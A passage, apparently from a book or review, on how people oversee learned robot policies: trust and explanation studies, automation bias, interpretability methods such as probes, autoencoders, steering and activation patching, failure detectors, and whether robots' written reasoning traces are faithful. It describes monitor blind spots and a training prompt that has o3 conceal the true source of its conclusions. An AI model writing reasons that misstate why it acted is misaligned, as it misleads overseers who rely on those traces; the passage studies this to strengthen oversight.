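| Explanation | Trust | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Planned steps, live | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Forces on the gripper, live | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both, live | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Written summary at the end | No significant difference | 0.55 |

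The written summary improved people's predictions without significantly increasing their trust. A company that tested explanations only with trust ratings might have discarded a helpful one.

The trust results are also less secure than the others. There are ten possible pairs of groups for each measure, so some differences could easily appear by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. Only two comparisons in the table meet that standard, both for prediction, in the groups that saw the planned steps (0.002 with the forces and 0.004 without). The lowest p-value for trust was 0.019.

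All five groups had watched the same robot succeed once and fail once. Even if the increase in trust is real, the ratings don't show why people who saw the planned steps rated the robot higher. They might have had a good reason, for example that its plan was sensible and only a small slip had spoiled it, or a moving diagram may simply have made the robot look rational.

Displaying the forces had no clear effect on people, but the software that used those forces was important to the robot's performance. On the bottle with the pinch cap, that software did better alone than the planner did. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that inspire the most trust need not be those that make it perform well. Someone investigating a broken bottle might therefore need the force data, even though users found it unhelpful.

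This robot had learned its behaviour, but it is still closer to the robots with written plans than to *OpenVLA*'s model. People had divided the demonstrations into segments and labelled them "push", "twist" and so on, and the robot learned to arrange those labels. The display was readable because people had supplied its words before the robot began learning.

In the more recent experiment by Belsare and colleagues, better cooperation did not reliably bring more trust. When people sorted recycling, a box around the robot's target raised trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. None of the other three displays raised it significantly, and none of the four did on the shelving task. People's preferences also depended on the task. For shelving, 52% preferred to see the confidence values on the screen. For recycling, where the table was more cluttered, 16% preferred the confidence values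 and 48% chose the simple box. One participant had not looked at the labels or numbers while sorting.

### Predicting a learned policy

People who judge current learned policies often have only a few videos and a success rate to go on. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested what ordinary people make of such information. They took 16 tasks from published evaluations of three robot policies, including *OpenVLA*'s model, recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 of them. Before each task, people saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four facts:

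- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- a likely way for it to fail
- its success rate on a similar task
- a way in which it had failed on that similar task

Participants said how confident they were that the robot would succeed at a task, and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers picked each video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the policy's real success rate on that task.

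Every kind of information made people feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. That is less accurate than predicting success every time, because the policies succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. The scoring may partly explain this poor result, since participants weren't asked for a yes or no and the researchers counted a neutral answer about the robot's chances as a prediction of failure. Still, the participants had unusually good information. The "estimates" were the measured success rates for those tasks, while a robot in someone's home would have to estimate its own.

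Comfort and trust also depended much more on the robot's success rate than on how much people knew. The success rate explained 26% of the variation in whether people would trust the robot to do the task alone, while the number of facts on display explained only about 1%. Relying on the success rate is sensible, but when people were most confident that the robot would succeed, its average success rate was only about 76%. Someone that confident about the kitchen arm might leave the room while it carried a vase, even though it fails about one time in four.

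Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely publish how robots fail, including the worst cases. In their smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf using a policy learned from demonstrations. One person worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor. A success rate doesn't distinguish a dropped can from one left on the table, because both count as failures. A description of likely failures may therefore help people prepare for an accident, even if it doesn't help them predict whether the robot will succeed.

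Neither the success rates nor the failure descriptions gave people the policy's reasons. Another approach is to teach people how a robot chooses, so they can work out what it will do in a new situation. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, did this with simulated robots in small grids. One was a taxi that delivered a package and paid a penalty for crossing mud. Each of the robot's choices tells an observer something about the size of the penalty, which Narayan expresses as

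$$w^\top(\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{alternative}}) \ge 0$$

Here $\mu$ counts the steps, mud squares and other features along a route, and $w$ gives the value of each. In an invented example, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the taxi takes five dry steps instead of three steps that include one square of mud. The penalty for mud must then be at least 2. If the taxi elsewhere crosses a square of mud to save four steps, the penalty is at most 4. An observer who has seen both choices can predict many others.

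Participants who reasoned in roughly this way predicted the robots best. Narayan's results also suggest that people remember a policy better if they see examples of wrong behaviour and put their reasoning into words. An owner who learned about a robot arm only from videos of it doing everything right might find it hard to say what it can't do.

A designer gave the taxi its penalty for mud, but no one gave an arm trained on demonstrations a penalty for breaking glass. An observer who saw the arm make a hundred careful movements and inferred that it "values" fragile objects could therefore be badly wrong about its next movement.

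### Noticing mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people find more mistakes when they can see how a machine works. People used a statistical model to help estimate apartment prices. The researchers varied how many facts about an apartment the model used and whether people could see its calculation. They measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far people departed from its advice, and whether they noticed its errors.

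People who could see the calculation were sometimes worse at spotting a serious mistake. The many numbers may have distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment. The owner of the kitchen arm could similarly miss the cup tilting while she reads confidence values. But reading an apartment's details is very different from watching a moving arm, so the result is a reason to test robot displays for this effect but doesn't show how large it would be.

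Written reasoning can be just as distracting. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find errors that researchers had put into the reasoning of language models. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more tended to detect fewer errors. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect.

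This finding is worrying for the oversight of robots that describe their plans before acting. Suppose the kitchen arm writes that it has found the cup, that the shelf is clear and that it will now lift the cup. The owner also wants the cup on the shelf, so she finds nothing wrong with the plan. But the plan doesn't mention that the cup is full of coffee, and she would have had to look at the cup to find out. An overseer can therefore miss a mistake even if every sentence the robot writes is true, and the robot's written reasons may also be inaccurate.

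*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. Paul Robinette and colleagues described an example in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot first guided participants in a calm situation. Then artificial smoke appeared and fire alarms sounded, and the participants had to decide whether to follow the robot's directions. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes before.

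The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that in further tests, some people followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette and colleagues could persuade participants not to follow it only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. They suggested that participants who followed it may have realized they weren't in danger, acted out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. The sample was also small. If 13 people saw the bad navigation and all 13 followed anyway, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as about one in five.

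*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that people do respond to repeated failures. After one failure, 90% were willing to let the robot try again, but only 63% were after two. Unlike the people in the 2016 experiment, they weren't fleeing a fire, which may explain much of the difference in results. When the robot responded to its failures with facial expressions and sounds, people felt better about it, but their belief in its reliability only partly recovered. This seems right, since an apology from the kitchen arm wouldn't show that its grip had improved.

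The paper proposes that robots switch to a safer mode or ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. Such a rule would not depend on the owner noticing a pattern, but the robot would have to recognize its own errors. A robot arm that mistakes a dirty cup for a clean one, for example, would count the task as a success.

### Watching for a long time

A display that works in a one-hour experiment may not hold an operator's attention after months on the job. Participants in these experiments had a reason to concentrate, because they had agreed to take part and the robot was new to them. Schroder and colleagues' sessions lasted about 50 minutes, and Belsare and colleagues' about 75. Uber's operator in Tempe, by contrast, was driving a route that the company's cars had covered tens of thousands of times.

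*Attune* (2026) describes the work of people who remotely monitor delivery robots on pavements, search-and-rescue robots and machines in hazardous areas. Some watch camera feeds continuously for long periods, while others wait for an alert and deal with exceptions. Those who wait for alerts can oversee more robots, but they have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, and they aren't alerted to mistakes the robot hasn't detected. A poor interface can overload operators, misdirect their attention and make it harder to remember what they have seen.

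Explanations also take time to read. In an invented example, each robot asks for help every 30 minutes on average and an operator needs two minutes to answer, so 15 robots take up all of the operator's time. If the operator also spends 30 seconds reading the robot's reasons each time, the limit falls to 12. In practice the limit would be lower, since requests sometimes arrive together. A company would have to decide whether better answers are worth the extra staff.

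The evidence on workload is mixed. In the studies from 2017, operators could benefit from more transparency without a higher workload. Schroder and colleagues found that workload scores rose from 29.9 with the list of main steps to 37.9 with the full version. The findings may differ because people using the full version could also edit the plan, which is more work than reading it. The increase was significant only for clearing a table, the easiest of the three tasks. People doing that task had little need to adjust anything, and one called the extra features unnecessary.

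In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The participants could send the robot to a new point if they thought it was having difficulty. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to. A manufacturer that tests its warning display only on its own engineers could therefore misjudge how customers will use it.

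Even people experienced at steering robots remotely often make poor corrections. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight such people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and took control when they thought it necessary. The researchers compared each correction with what the robot would have done, using an estimate of how much each movement helped to complete the task. The human movement was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. This may understate how much people helped, since a movement that looks worse at first can be part of a good recovery. But a robot that learns from every correction as if it were right will also learn some of its supervisors' mistakes.

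The participants tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. A stalled robot is easy to notice, even for someone who doesn't know what it is trying to do. But if an arm smoothly carries a dirty cup to the shelf, its owner would have to know which cup it had picked and remember that the cup was dirty to notice the mistake.

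## Experiments that read a robot's neural network from inside

A supervisor watching a robot arm carry a dirty cup smoothly to the shelf sees no sign of trouble. The network's activations might reveal the problem if an engineer could tell from them which cup the network had selected and whether it had detected the dirt. Researchers have started to look for such information in vision-language-action models, mostly with methods developed for language models. A network can compute a fact without using it, so an engineer who finds this information also has to show that the arm would have moved differently without it.

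### Reading one fact with a probe

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the kitchen arm's network registers that the gripper is holding a cup. The engineer runs the arm 200 times, saves one layer's activations at many moments, and uses the force sensor to mark each moment "holding" or "not holding". A training procedure then looks for numbers $w$ and $b$ that make the score

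$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

positive when the arm holds a cup and negative when it doesn't, where $a$ is the list of activations. Finally, the engineer tries the probe on new runs. If it is right 98% of the time (an invented figure), the layer contains the information, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract.

The probe may still have learned to detect the arm's height rather than whether it is holding a cup, because in those 200 runs the arm probably held a cup whenever it was high above the counter. Adding runs in which the arm rises with an empty gripper would reveal this. However, no number of extra runs can show that the later layers use the information the probe detects.

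Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report a case in which a robot barely used information that its network contained. They gave five VLAs, ranging from SmolVLA, with 450 million weights, to OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA with seven billion, several kinds of instruction, including ordinary, empty and negated ones. In every model, a probe on the late layers could identify the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, was told *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary instruction. An overseer who found the negation in the activations and concluded that the arm would stay still would have been wrong almost every time.

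The models did use the instruction when the picture alone did not make the goal clear. In simulated tasks with several possible goals in the same scene, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% when the researchers removed the instruction. In tasks where the goal could be inferred from the objects, π0.5's rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of those tasks without the instruction.

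### Rewriting activations as features

Probes find only the facts that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. The part of π0.5 that generates movements works with lists of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoders of Grant and colleagues turn such a list $h$ into four or eight times as many features, set all but the 64 largest to zero, and rebuild the list from those:

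$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_{64}\big(W(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^\top z + b$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until $\hat h$ is close to $h$, without anyone choosing the features. For the kitchen arm, one feature might be active mainly when a cup is in view and another when the gripper closes. To find a "cup" feature, the engineer compares each feature's activity in runs with and without a cup. This again shows only a correlation, so the next step is to set the suspected feature to zero and run the arm.

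The result can be hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% of combinations of concept and task for SmolVLA, and in 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They think the networks spread each concept over several features. So if an engineer removes the "cup" feature and the arm still picks up the cup, the engineer can't conclude that the network wasn't using information about the cup. Some features that the researchers had labelled with a concept also turned out to control general movements.

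A stricter test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the network and run the robot on them. π0.5 plans 50 movements at a time and has separate activations for each. When Grant and colleagues averaged these before rebuilding them, the autoencoder still accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Suppose the kitchen arm plans to keep its gripper open for 30 movements and then close it for 20. An average has one value for all 50, so it doesn't record when the gripper should close. The arm needs that timing to pick up a cup, even though the timing may account for very little of the variation in the activations.

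The original OpenVLA model failed the same test for a different reason. The rebuilt activations accounted for 87% to 96% of the variation, but the robot failed every task unless the researchers replaced activations in only the last layer. As with rounding errors in a replay, a small deviation can change which movement code the model picks, which may change later codes too.

### Steering with readable directions

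*Steering* means changing chosen activations while the robot runs and observing whether its behaviour changes. Häon and colleagues used the fixed vectors in a network's layers, which the activations multiply and add together. Each vector makes some entries in the model's vocabulary more likely, so an engineer can label it with the words it favours most. To make the kitchen arm gentler, the engineer would collect a set $S$ of vectors that favour words like "careful" and hold their multipliers at a chosen strength $\alpha$, whatever the camera picks up:

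$$[\tilde f_\theta(x)]_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ [f_\theta(x)]_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the grip then loosens, and doesn't loosen when the engineer does the same with randomly chosen vectors, those vectors can influence the grip.

Häon and colleagues first checked whether vectors in π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, had readable meanings. They examined ten random vectors from each of its 18 layers and counted a vector as patterned if at least four of its 30 top-ranked words had something in common. By this standard, the robot model was about as readable as the vision-and-language model it was built on. The standard is lenient, since the other 26 words can be unrelated. Among the six vectors they later chose to represent "low", one had "high" as its second-ranked word.

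They then steered OpenVLA's model in ten long simulated tasks. With 10 or 20 vectors in each set, the "fast" sets moved the end of the arm about 28% further on average than the "slow" sets, although in some settings the difference was close to zero. With the "up" vectors, changing only the later half of the layers had nearly as much effect as changing all of them, while changing only the earlier half had very little effect.

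For the physical tests, the researchers trained a version of π0 on 75 demonstrations of a UR5 arm putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of it putting a toy seal on a plate. The demonstrations varied in height or speed, but the instructions didn't mention this. Steering with "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and steering with "slow" vectors produced the smallest steps. The "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect, perhaps because the model already moved high and fast by default. Random vectors also had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

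The speed test measured the effect of steering indirectly. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers computed the commands for every setting at each step but had the robot carry out only the unsteered ones. They measured how far the steered commands would have moved the arm at each step, and the arm never completed a whole movement at the slower speed.

Steering shows that a set of vectors can change a movement, but not that they normally determine it. Similarly, sandbags in the boot can slow a car without explaining its usual speed. Häon and colleagues also warn that their grouping can mix up "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which is a serious confusion for a kitchen arm holding a glass.

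### Swapping activations between runs

*Activation patching* replaces activations from one run with those from another to test whether they cause the behaviour. Suppose the kitchen arm gets the same picture twice, once with the instruction "put the cup on the left shelf" and once with "put the cup on the right shelf". The engineer saves the activations from the "left" run, then repeats the "right" run with those activations inserted at one layer and measures how far the movement shifts towards the left shelf.

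Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, define the effect of a layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})$$

where $M$ is the error compared with a recorded demonstration, "clean" refers to the original instruction and "corrupt" to the altered one. In invented numbers, the error might be 0.2 with the original instruction and 1.0 with the altered one. If patching layer 5 reduces it to 0.4, that layer's activations undo three quarters of the damage. If patching layer 12 reduces it only to 0.95, layer 12 contributes little. Since nothing else differs between the two versions of the altered run, the engineer can attribute the shift to the activations that were swapped.

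Wulff and Cangelosi applied this to π0.5 and to GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, using 10,000 moments from recorded simulated tasks. They altered the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction
- naming an object that wasn't in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and deleted instructions, but much less to general words or absent objects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. If asked for a glass that is still in the dishwasher, a kitchen arm with this weakness might move towards a cup instead.

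The two models processed these changes in different layers. In GR00T the effects were concentrated in the first ten or so of 32 layers, with peaks for directions at layers 3, 5 and 7. In π0.5 they appeared in the very first layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. π0.5 was more sensitive to changed verbs, and GR00T to changed nouns.

Locating an effect inside the network doesn't show whether the model understood the instruction. The researchers always compared the model's output with the original demonstration, in which the robot went, for example, to the left plate. The output would move away from that demonstration whether the model correctly obeyed the reversed instruction or was merely confused. Because the researchers worked only with recorded data, they couldn't watch which happened.

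By Wulff and Cangelosi's formula, a negative value means that restoring the correct activations reduced the error, as one would expect from any layer that uses the instruction. But they suggest that negative values in some late layers may come from cases where corrupting the instruction happened to improve the prediction. The size of an effect is therefore more reliable evidence than its sign.

Each patch requires another run of the network, so patching many layers takes a lot of computation. A shortcut called *attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the error. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. In several π0.5 layers, the shortcut estimated the effect of reversed directions as near zero when actual patching found a large one. An investigator who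 had tested the shortcut on GR00T and then used it on π0.5 could have wrongly ruled out the layers that mattered.

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single moments to whole runs. They recorded activations while a robot did one task, then inserted them at every step of a run with a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 such runs, π0.5's commands resembled those for the recorded task rather than the requested one 99.6% of the time. Inserting random numbers of the same overall size instead disrupted the robot's behavior without making it do the recorded task.

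The researchers repeated this experiment on a real UR10e arm. When they inserted activations recorded during block stacking, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm followed the recorded task in 18 of 26 runs. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and sometimes closed its gripper on nothing.

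In π0.5, Grant and colleagues replaced activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, for all 50 planned movements at once. The network has done nearly all of its computation by then, so inserting old activations there is a little like replaying old commands. The experiment shows that the late layers hold positions rather than a general idea such as "pick up the toy". Grant and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that these models store movements tied to positions in the workspace and that this explains why robots fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. But the experiment doesn't show that the policy ignores where things are, and without the inserted activations the same arm did go to the moved object.

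### Whether the findings carry over to other models

The five models in Grant and colleagues' study give little support for the idea that what an overseer learns about one robot's network will apply to the next. The table shows how often the robot followed the inserted task instead of the competing one, and how often it succeeded when using activations that were rebuilt either separately for each position or as an average.

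| Model | Inserted task won | Success, separate | Success, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 67% | 66% |

Averaging severely harmed two models, did not harm two others and apparently helped X-VLA. The results also depended on how the researchers inserted the rebuilt activations. OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed when they added only the change the autoencoder made, instead of replacing the whole activation. So averaging can destroy information that a robot needs even when the reconstruction looks excellent, though it doesn't always.

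The figures in the first column also depend on how they are calculated. They exclude moments when the command was about equally similar to both tasks, which made up 60% of all moments for X-VLA. GR00T's 57% comes from comparing commands, while comparing how the end of the arm actually moved gives 6.7%.

One finding held more widely, in four of the five models. Grant and colleagues could make up for a missing instruction by editing activations in the part that processes pictures and language, and the robot then chose the right goal. Edits for the wrong task didn't work, and neither did random ones. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no such separate part.

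None of these studies explains more than a small share of a network. Häon and colleagues steered with at most 40 of the roughly 350,000 vectors in OpenVLA's model, or about 0.011%. Wulff and Cangelosi looked only at the modules that generate movements, which in π0.5 hold about 9% of the weights. Grant and colleagues covered far more layers, with over 520 autoencoders, but they used only 79 concept names to label features, and most of the autoencoders have thousands of features each. People may understand very few of an autoencoder's features even when it accounts for 95% of the variation in the activations.

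Häon and colleagues found that a vector's meaning can shift between models, between tasks and over time. If the manufacturer retrains the kitchen arm's policy, a probe that used to detect a held cup may start giving wrong results, and nobody will notice without testing it again.

### Warning that a run is going wrong

A supervisor could oversee a robot without knowing what each feature means if the activations reliably predicted failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector designed to predict VLA failures from activations on tasks the detector has never encountered. Such warnings are needed because VLAs that succeed 80% to 90% of the time on familiar tasks often succeed only 30% to 60% of the time on new ones.

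The detector is a small network $g$ that reads the VLA's last layer. In one version, it turns the activations $e_\tau$ at each moment into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up as the run goes on:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

It raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a limit. Its training data are runs that people have marked as successes or failures, without noting when or why a failure began. It adds less than a millisecond of computation per decision.

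To set the limit, engineers collect successful runs and draw a curve above their scores, so that a new successful run should have at most, say, a 5% chance of ever crossing it. This method is called *conformal prediction*. The 5% applies to the whole run, which matters because if each of the 60 decisions in a ten-second reach had its own independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 95% of successful runs would set one off.

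The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the limit, and runs on an unfamiliar task may not. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen level in three of the five sets of tests.

The main measure in *SAFE* is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which would be 50% if scores were assigned at random.

| Robot model | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
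|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 73% | 73% |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 90% | 80% |
| π0, simulated | 74% | 73% |
| Reproduction of π0, second simulator | 90% | 85% |

The average on new tasks was 78%, about four points better than the best rival method. On a real arm with 13 tasks, such as putting a marker in a cup, no method got above 64% on new ones. *SAFE* suggests this is because failures on the real arm were more varied than in some simulations, where failing runs looked alike inside the network because the arm drifted into odd positions or froze. The real arm's failures also produced activations that were harder to tell apart from those of successes, even though the test setting was less varied than a home.

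In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, whose detectors learn only from successful runs and raise an alarm when the robot's observations or planned movements look unfamiliar. Engineers therefore don't have to collect examples of every possible failure. The team tested the detectors in simulation and on real robots folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy an operator could expect, because they use whichever detector did best in each test, and an operator has to choose one in advance.

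Unfamiliar conditions can set off the detectors without being dangerous. When the researchers crumpled the towel beforehand or used a green one instead of white or grey, detectors with limits set under ordinary conditions at times flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but the owner of a kitchen robot arm can't be expected to do that for every new towel. Each policy did only one task, so the results don't show how well the method would work on new tasks.

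Neither study shows that people can count on much time to react. *SAFE* measures detection time as a fraction of the run and finds that alarms can come early, sometimes before a person would have stepped in. But in its examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper. Xu and colleagues found that their better detectors usually raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended. That is useful when the robot is handling towels, but a cup can slip halfway through a run, and an alarm at that moment would count as on time even though the cup is already falling.

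### Why most alarms can be false

The value of an alarm depends heavily on how often the robot fails. As an illustration, suppose the kitchen arm does 1,000 runs and fails in 2% of them. Its detector catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. Of the 20 failures it catches 18. Of the 980 successes it flags 49. The supervisor gets 67 alarms, of which only 27% are real. In general, with failure rate $p$, detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$,

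$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

The same detector performs very differently on other robots:

| Failure rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.2% | About 2 | About 50 | 3.5% |

The first row matters because researchers often test detectors on many failures. For the real arm, *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but a company that relied on the share of real alarms in such a test would expect far too high a share in a customer's kitchen. The last row shows that as the robot gets better, a larger share of its alarms are false. The supervisor then has more reason to ignore alarms at a time when real failures are rare and surprising.

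The illustration also assumes a detector with a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, higher than the 74% that Xu and colleagues measured on real robots. One way to get 74% is to catch 74% of failures and wrongly flag 26% of successes. At those rates, 1,000 runs with 20 failures would produce about 15 true alarms and 255 false ones.

A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the 2% case, a run that sets off an alarm has about a one in four chance of failing, compared with one in 50 for all runs, and checking 67 runs instead of 1,000 saves the supervisor a great deal of time. Whether the 49 unnecessary checks are acceptable depends on what a check involves. If the arm can pause and hold the cup for a few seconds while someone looks, the checks are worth it to avoid breaking the china. If the arm has to stop while carrying a pan of hot oil, the pause may itself be a hazard. A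 supervisor who checks only when the alarm sounds will also miss the two failures that don't set it off.

### What an alarm leaves unexplained

Even when an alarm is correct and the supervisor stops the arm in time, the detector has supplied only a single number that went over a limit. That number doesn't distinguish between a gripper that missed the handle, an arm that froze and a camera cable that came loose, which all need different repairs. Even the detector's designers may not know what it responds to. In one simulator, runs ended as soon as the robot succeeded, so failed runs lasted longer, and a detector that only counted time could have scored perfectly. *SAFE* compared runs at equal lengths to rule this out. Xu and colleagues noticed that their detectors sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made less use of the images.

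The dirty cup would probably not set off an alarm. A detector like the one in *SAFE* learns from runs that people labelled as failures or successes. If they labelled every run that ended with a cup on the shelf as a success, the detector was not trained to treat dirt as a failure. FAIL-Detect might react if the successful runs included no dirty cups, but it might equally react to a clean cup in a new colour.

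An alarm can still help an engineer find the explanation by other means. Xu and colleagues suggest examining the moments around each alarm to identify types of failure. If the kitchen arm makes ten decisions a second and the score began to climb two seconds before the cup slipped, the engineer has only about 20 decisions to replay and patch. The engineer still has to guess which activations to swap and what the arm should have done instead.

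## Experiments on the reasons robots write before they act

Some robots write a reasoning trace just before they move. Anyone can read a trace such as "blue cup, shelf 2" without decoding the model's activations, which helps an engineer who would otherwise have to guess what the arm should have done. The trace explains an action only if it is faithful to the process that produced the action, because a robot could write a sensible reason for a movement it would have made anyway.

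### How a robot learns to write a trace

DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights, receives a picture and an instruction and writes a few sentences. It then computes ten movements from all three. After the robot carries them out, the model receives a new picture and writes a new text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) print one of these texts in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. Asked to turn on a stove, the model wrote where the stove and its knob were, that the robot arm was close by, and that the next step was therefore to turn the knob.

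Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write this process as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $z$ is the text and $a$ is the movement. The last factor contains $o$ as well as $z$. The network can therefore compute the movement directly from the picture and ignore its own text, and the equation still holds.

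A model has to learn such text from examples, but most recordings of robot demonstrations come with only a one-line instruction. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, filled the gap with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it a video of each demonstration and the name of the task, and it listed the steps and marked when each one ended. The researchers checked the results by hand and trained a robot policy to minimize

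$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{reason}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

with both values of $\lambda$ set to 0.5. The first term is large when the model predicts Gemini's text badly, and the second when it predicts the recorded movements badly. Neither term measures whether the movements achieve what the text describes.

### Reasons written after the movement

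In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) published the prompt they used to generate reasoning for agents in simulated households. These agents choose actions like "pick apple", which the simulator carries out. For one set of tasks, the researchers collected 10,000 runs from an existing policy and discarded the few that failed. After the policy had finished the tasks, they gave each complete run, with its pictures, to OpenAI's o3 model and asked for reasoning that would justify every action.

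Several of the prompt's rules make the text read as if it were written before the robot acted. Each entry must give the reason before it names the action. o3 may use the whole run to work out a plan, but the entry for one step must not assume knowledge of later steps. o3 also receives a flag that records whether each action succeeded. It may use the flag, but it must present the success or failure as something visible in the image, and the prompt includes the instruction "don't say it in the output".

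These rules are practical, because the finished robot will not have access to the flag or to future events. But they can also make the training text give a false source for a conclusion. If the picture was unclear and o3 learned from the flag that a grasp had worked, the text still attributes that conclusion to the picture. A robot trained on many such entries could learn to write that it sees the cup in its gripper whenever it is in a situation where grasps usually succeed.

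A reason written afterwards can also be true without having caused the action. Suppose a person guiding the kitchen arm for a demonstration chooses the left cup because a kettle hides the right one from her view. Another model watches the video and writes, correctly, that the left cup is nearer. The arm then learns to reach left and write "nearer" when it sees this scene. If an owner reads this and moves the right cup closer, expecting the arm to switch, the arm may still reach left.

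The finished robot writes its text before it moves, so its movements may still come to depend on that text, wherever the words came from. Researchers have to test the trained model to find out whether they do.

### Three properties and how to test them

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's decisions, from faithful reasoning. Another useful distinction is between a reasoning trace that matches the action and one that causes it.

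| The trace | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Improves performance | Train and run the arm with and without traces, and count the dropped cups | Learning to write may have improved the network, which may still ignore what it writes |
| Matches the action | Check whether the arm writes "blue cup" and takes the blue cup | The text and the movement may each follow from the picture separately |
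| Causes the action | Change the text, keep the picture and instruction the same, and see which cup the arm takes | The word "blue" may matter while the rest of the trace does not |

### Performance

Singhi and colleagues trained the same small model on the same kind of runs with and without o3's reasons. The model succeeded in 65% of unfamiliar household tasks when trained with the reasons, compared with 58% without them. The gain was largest for instructions containing an "if", such as moving the apple only if the fridge is open, where success rose from 28% to 42%. For rearranging three objects, success fell slightly, from 68% to 64%.

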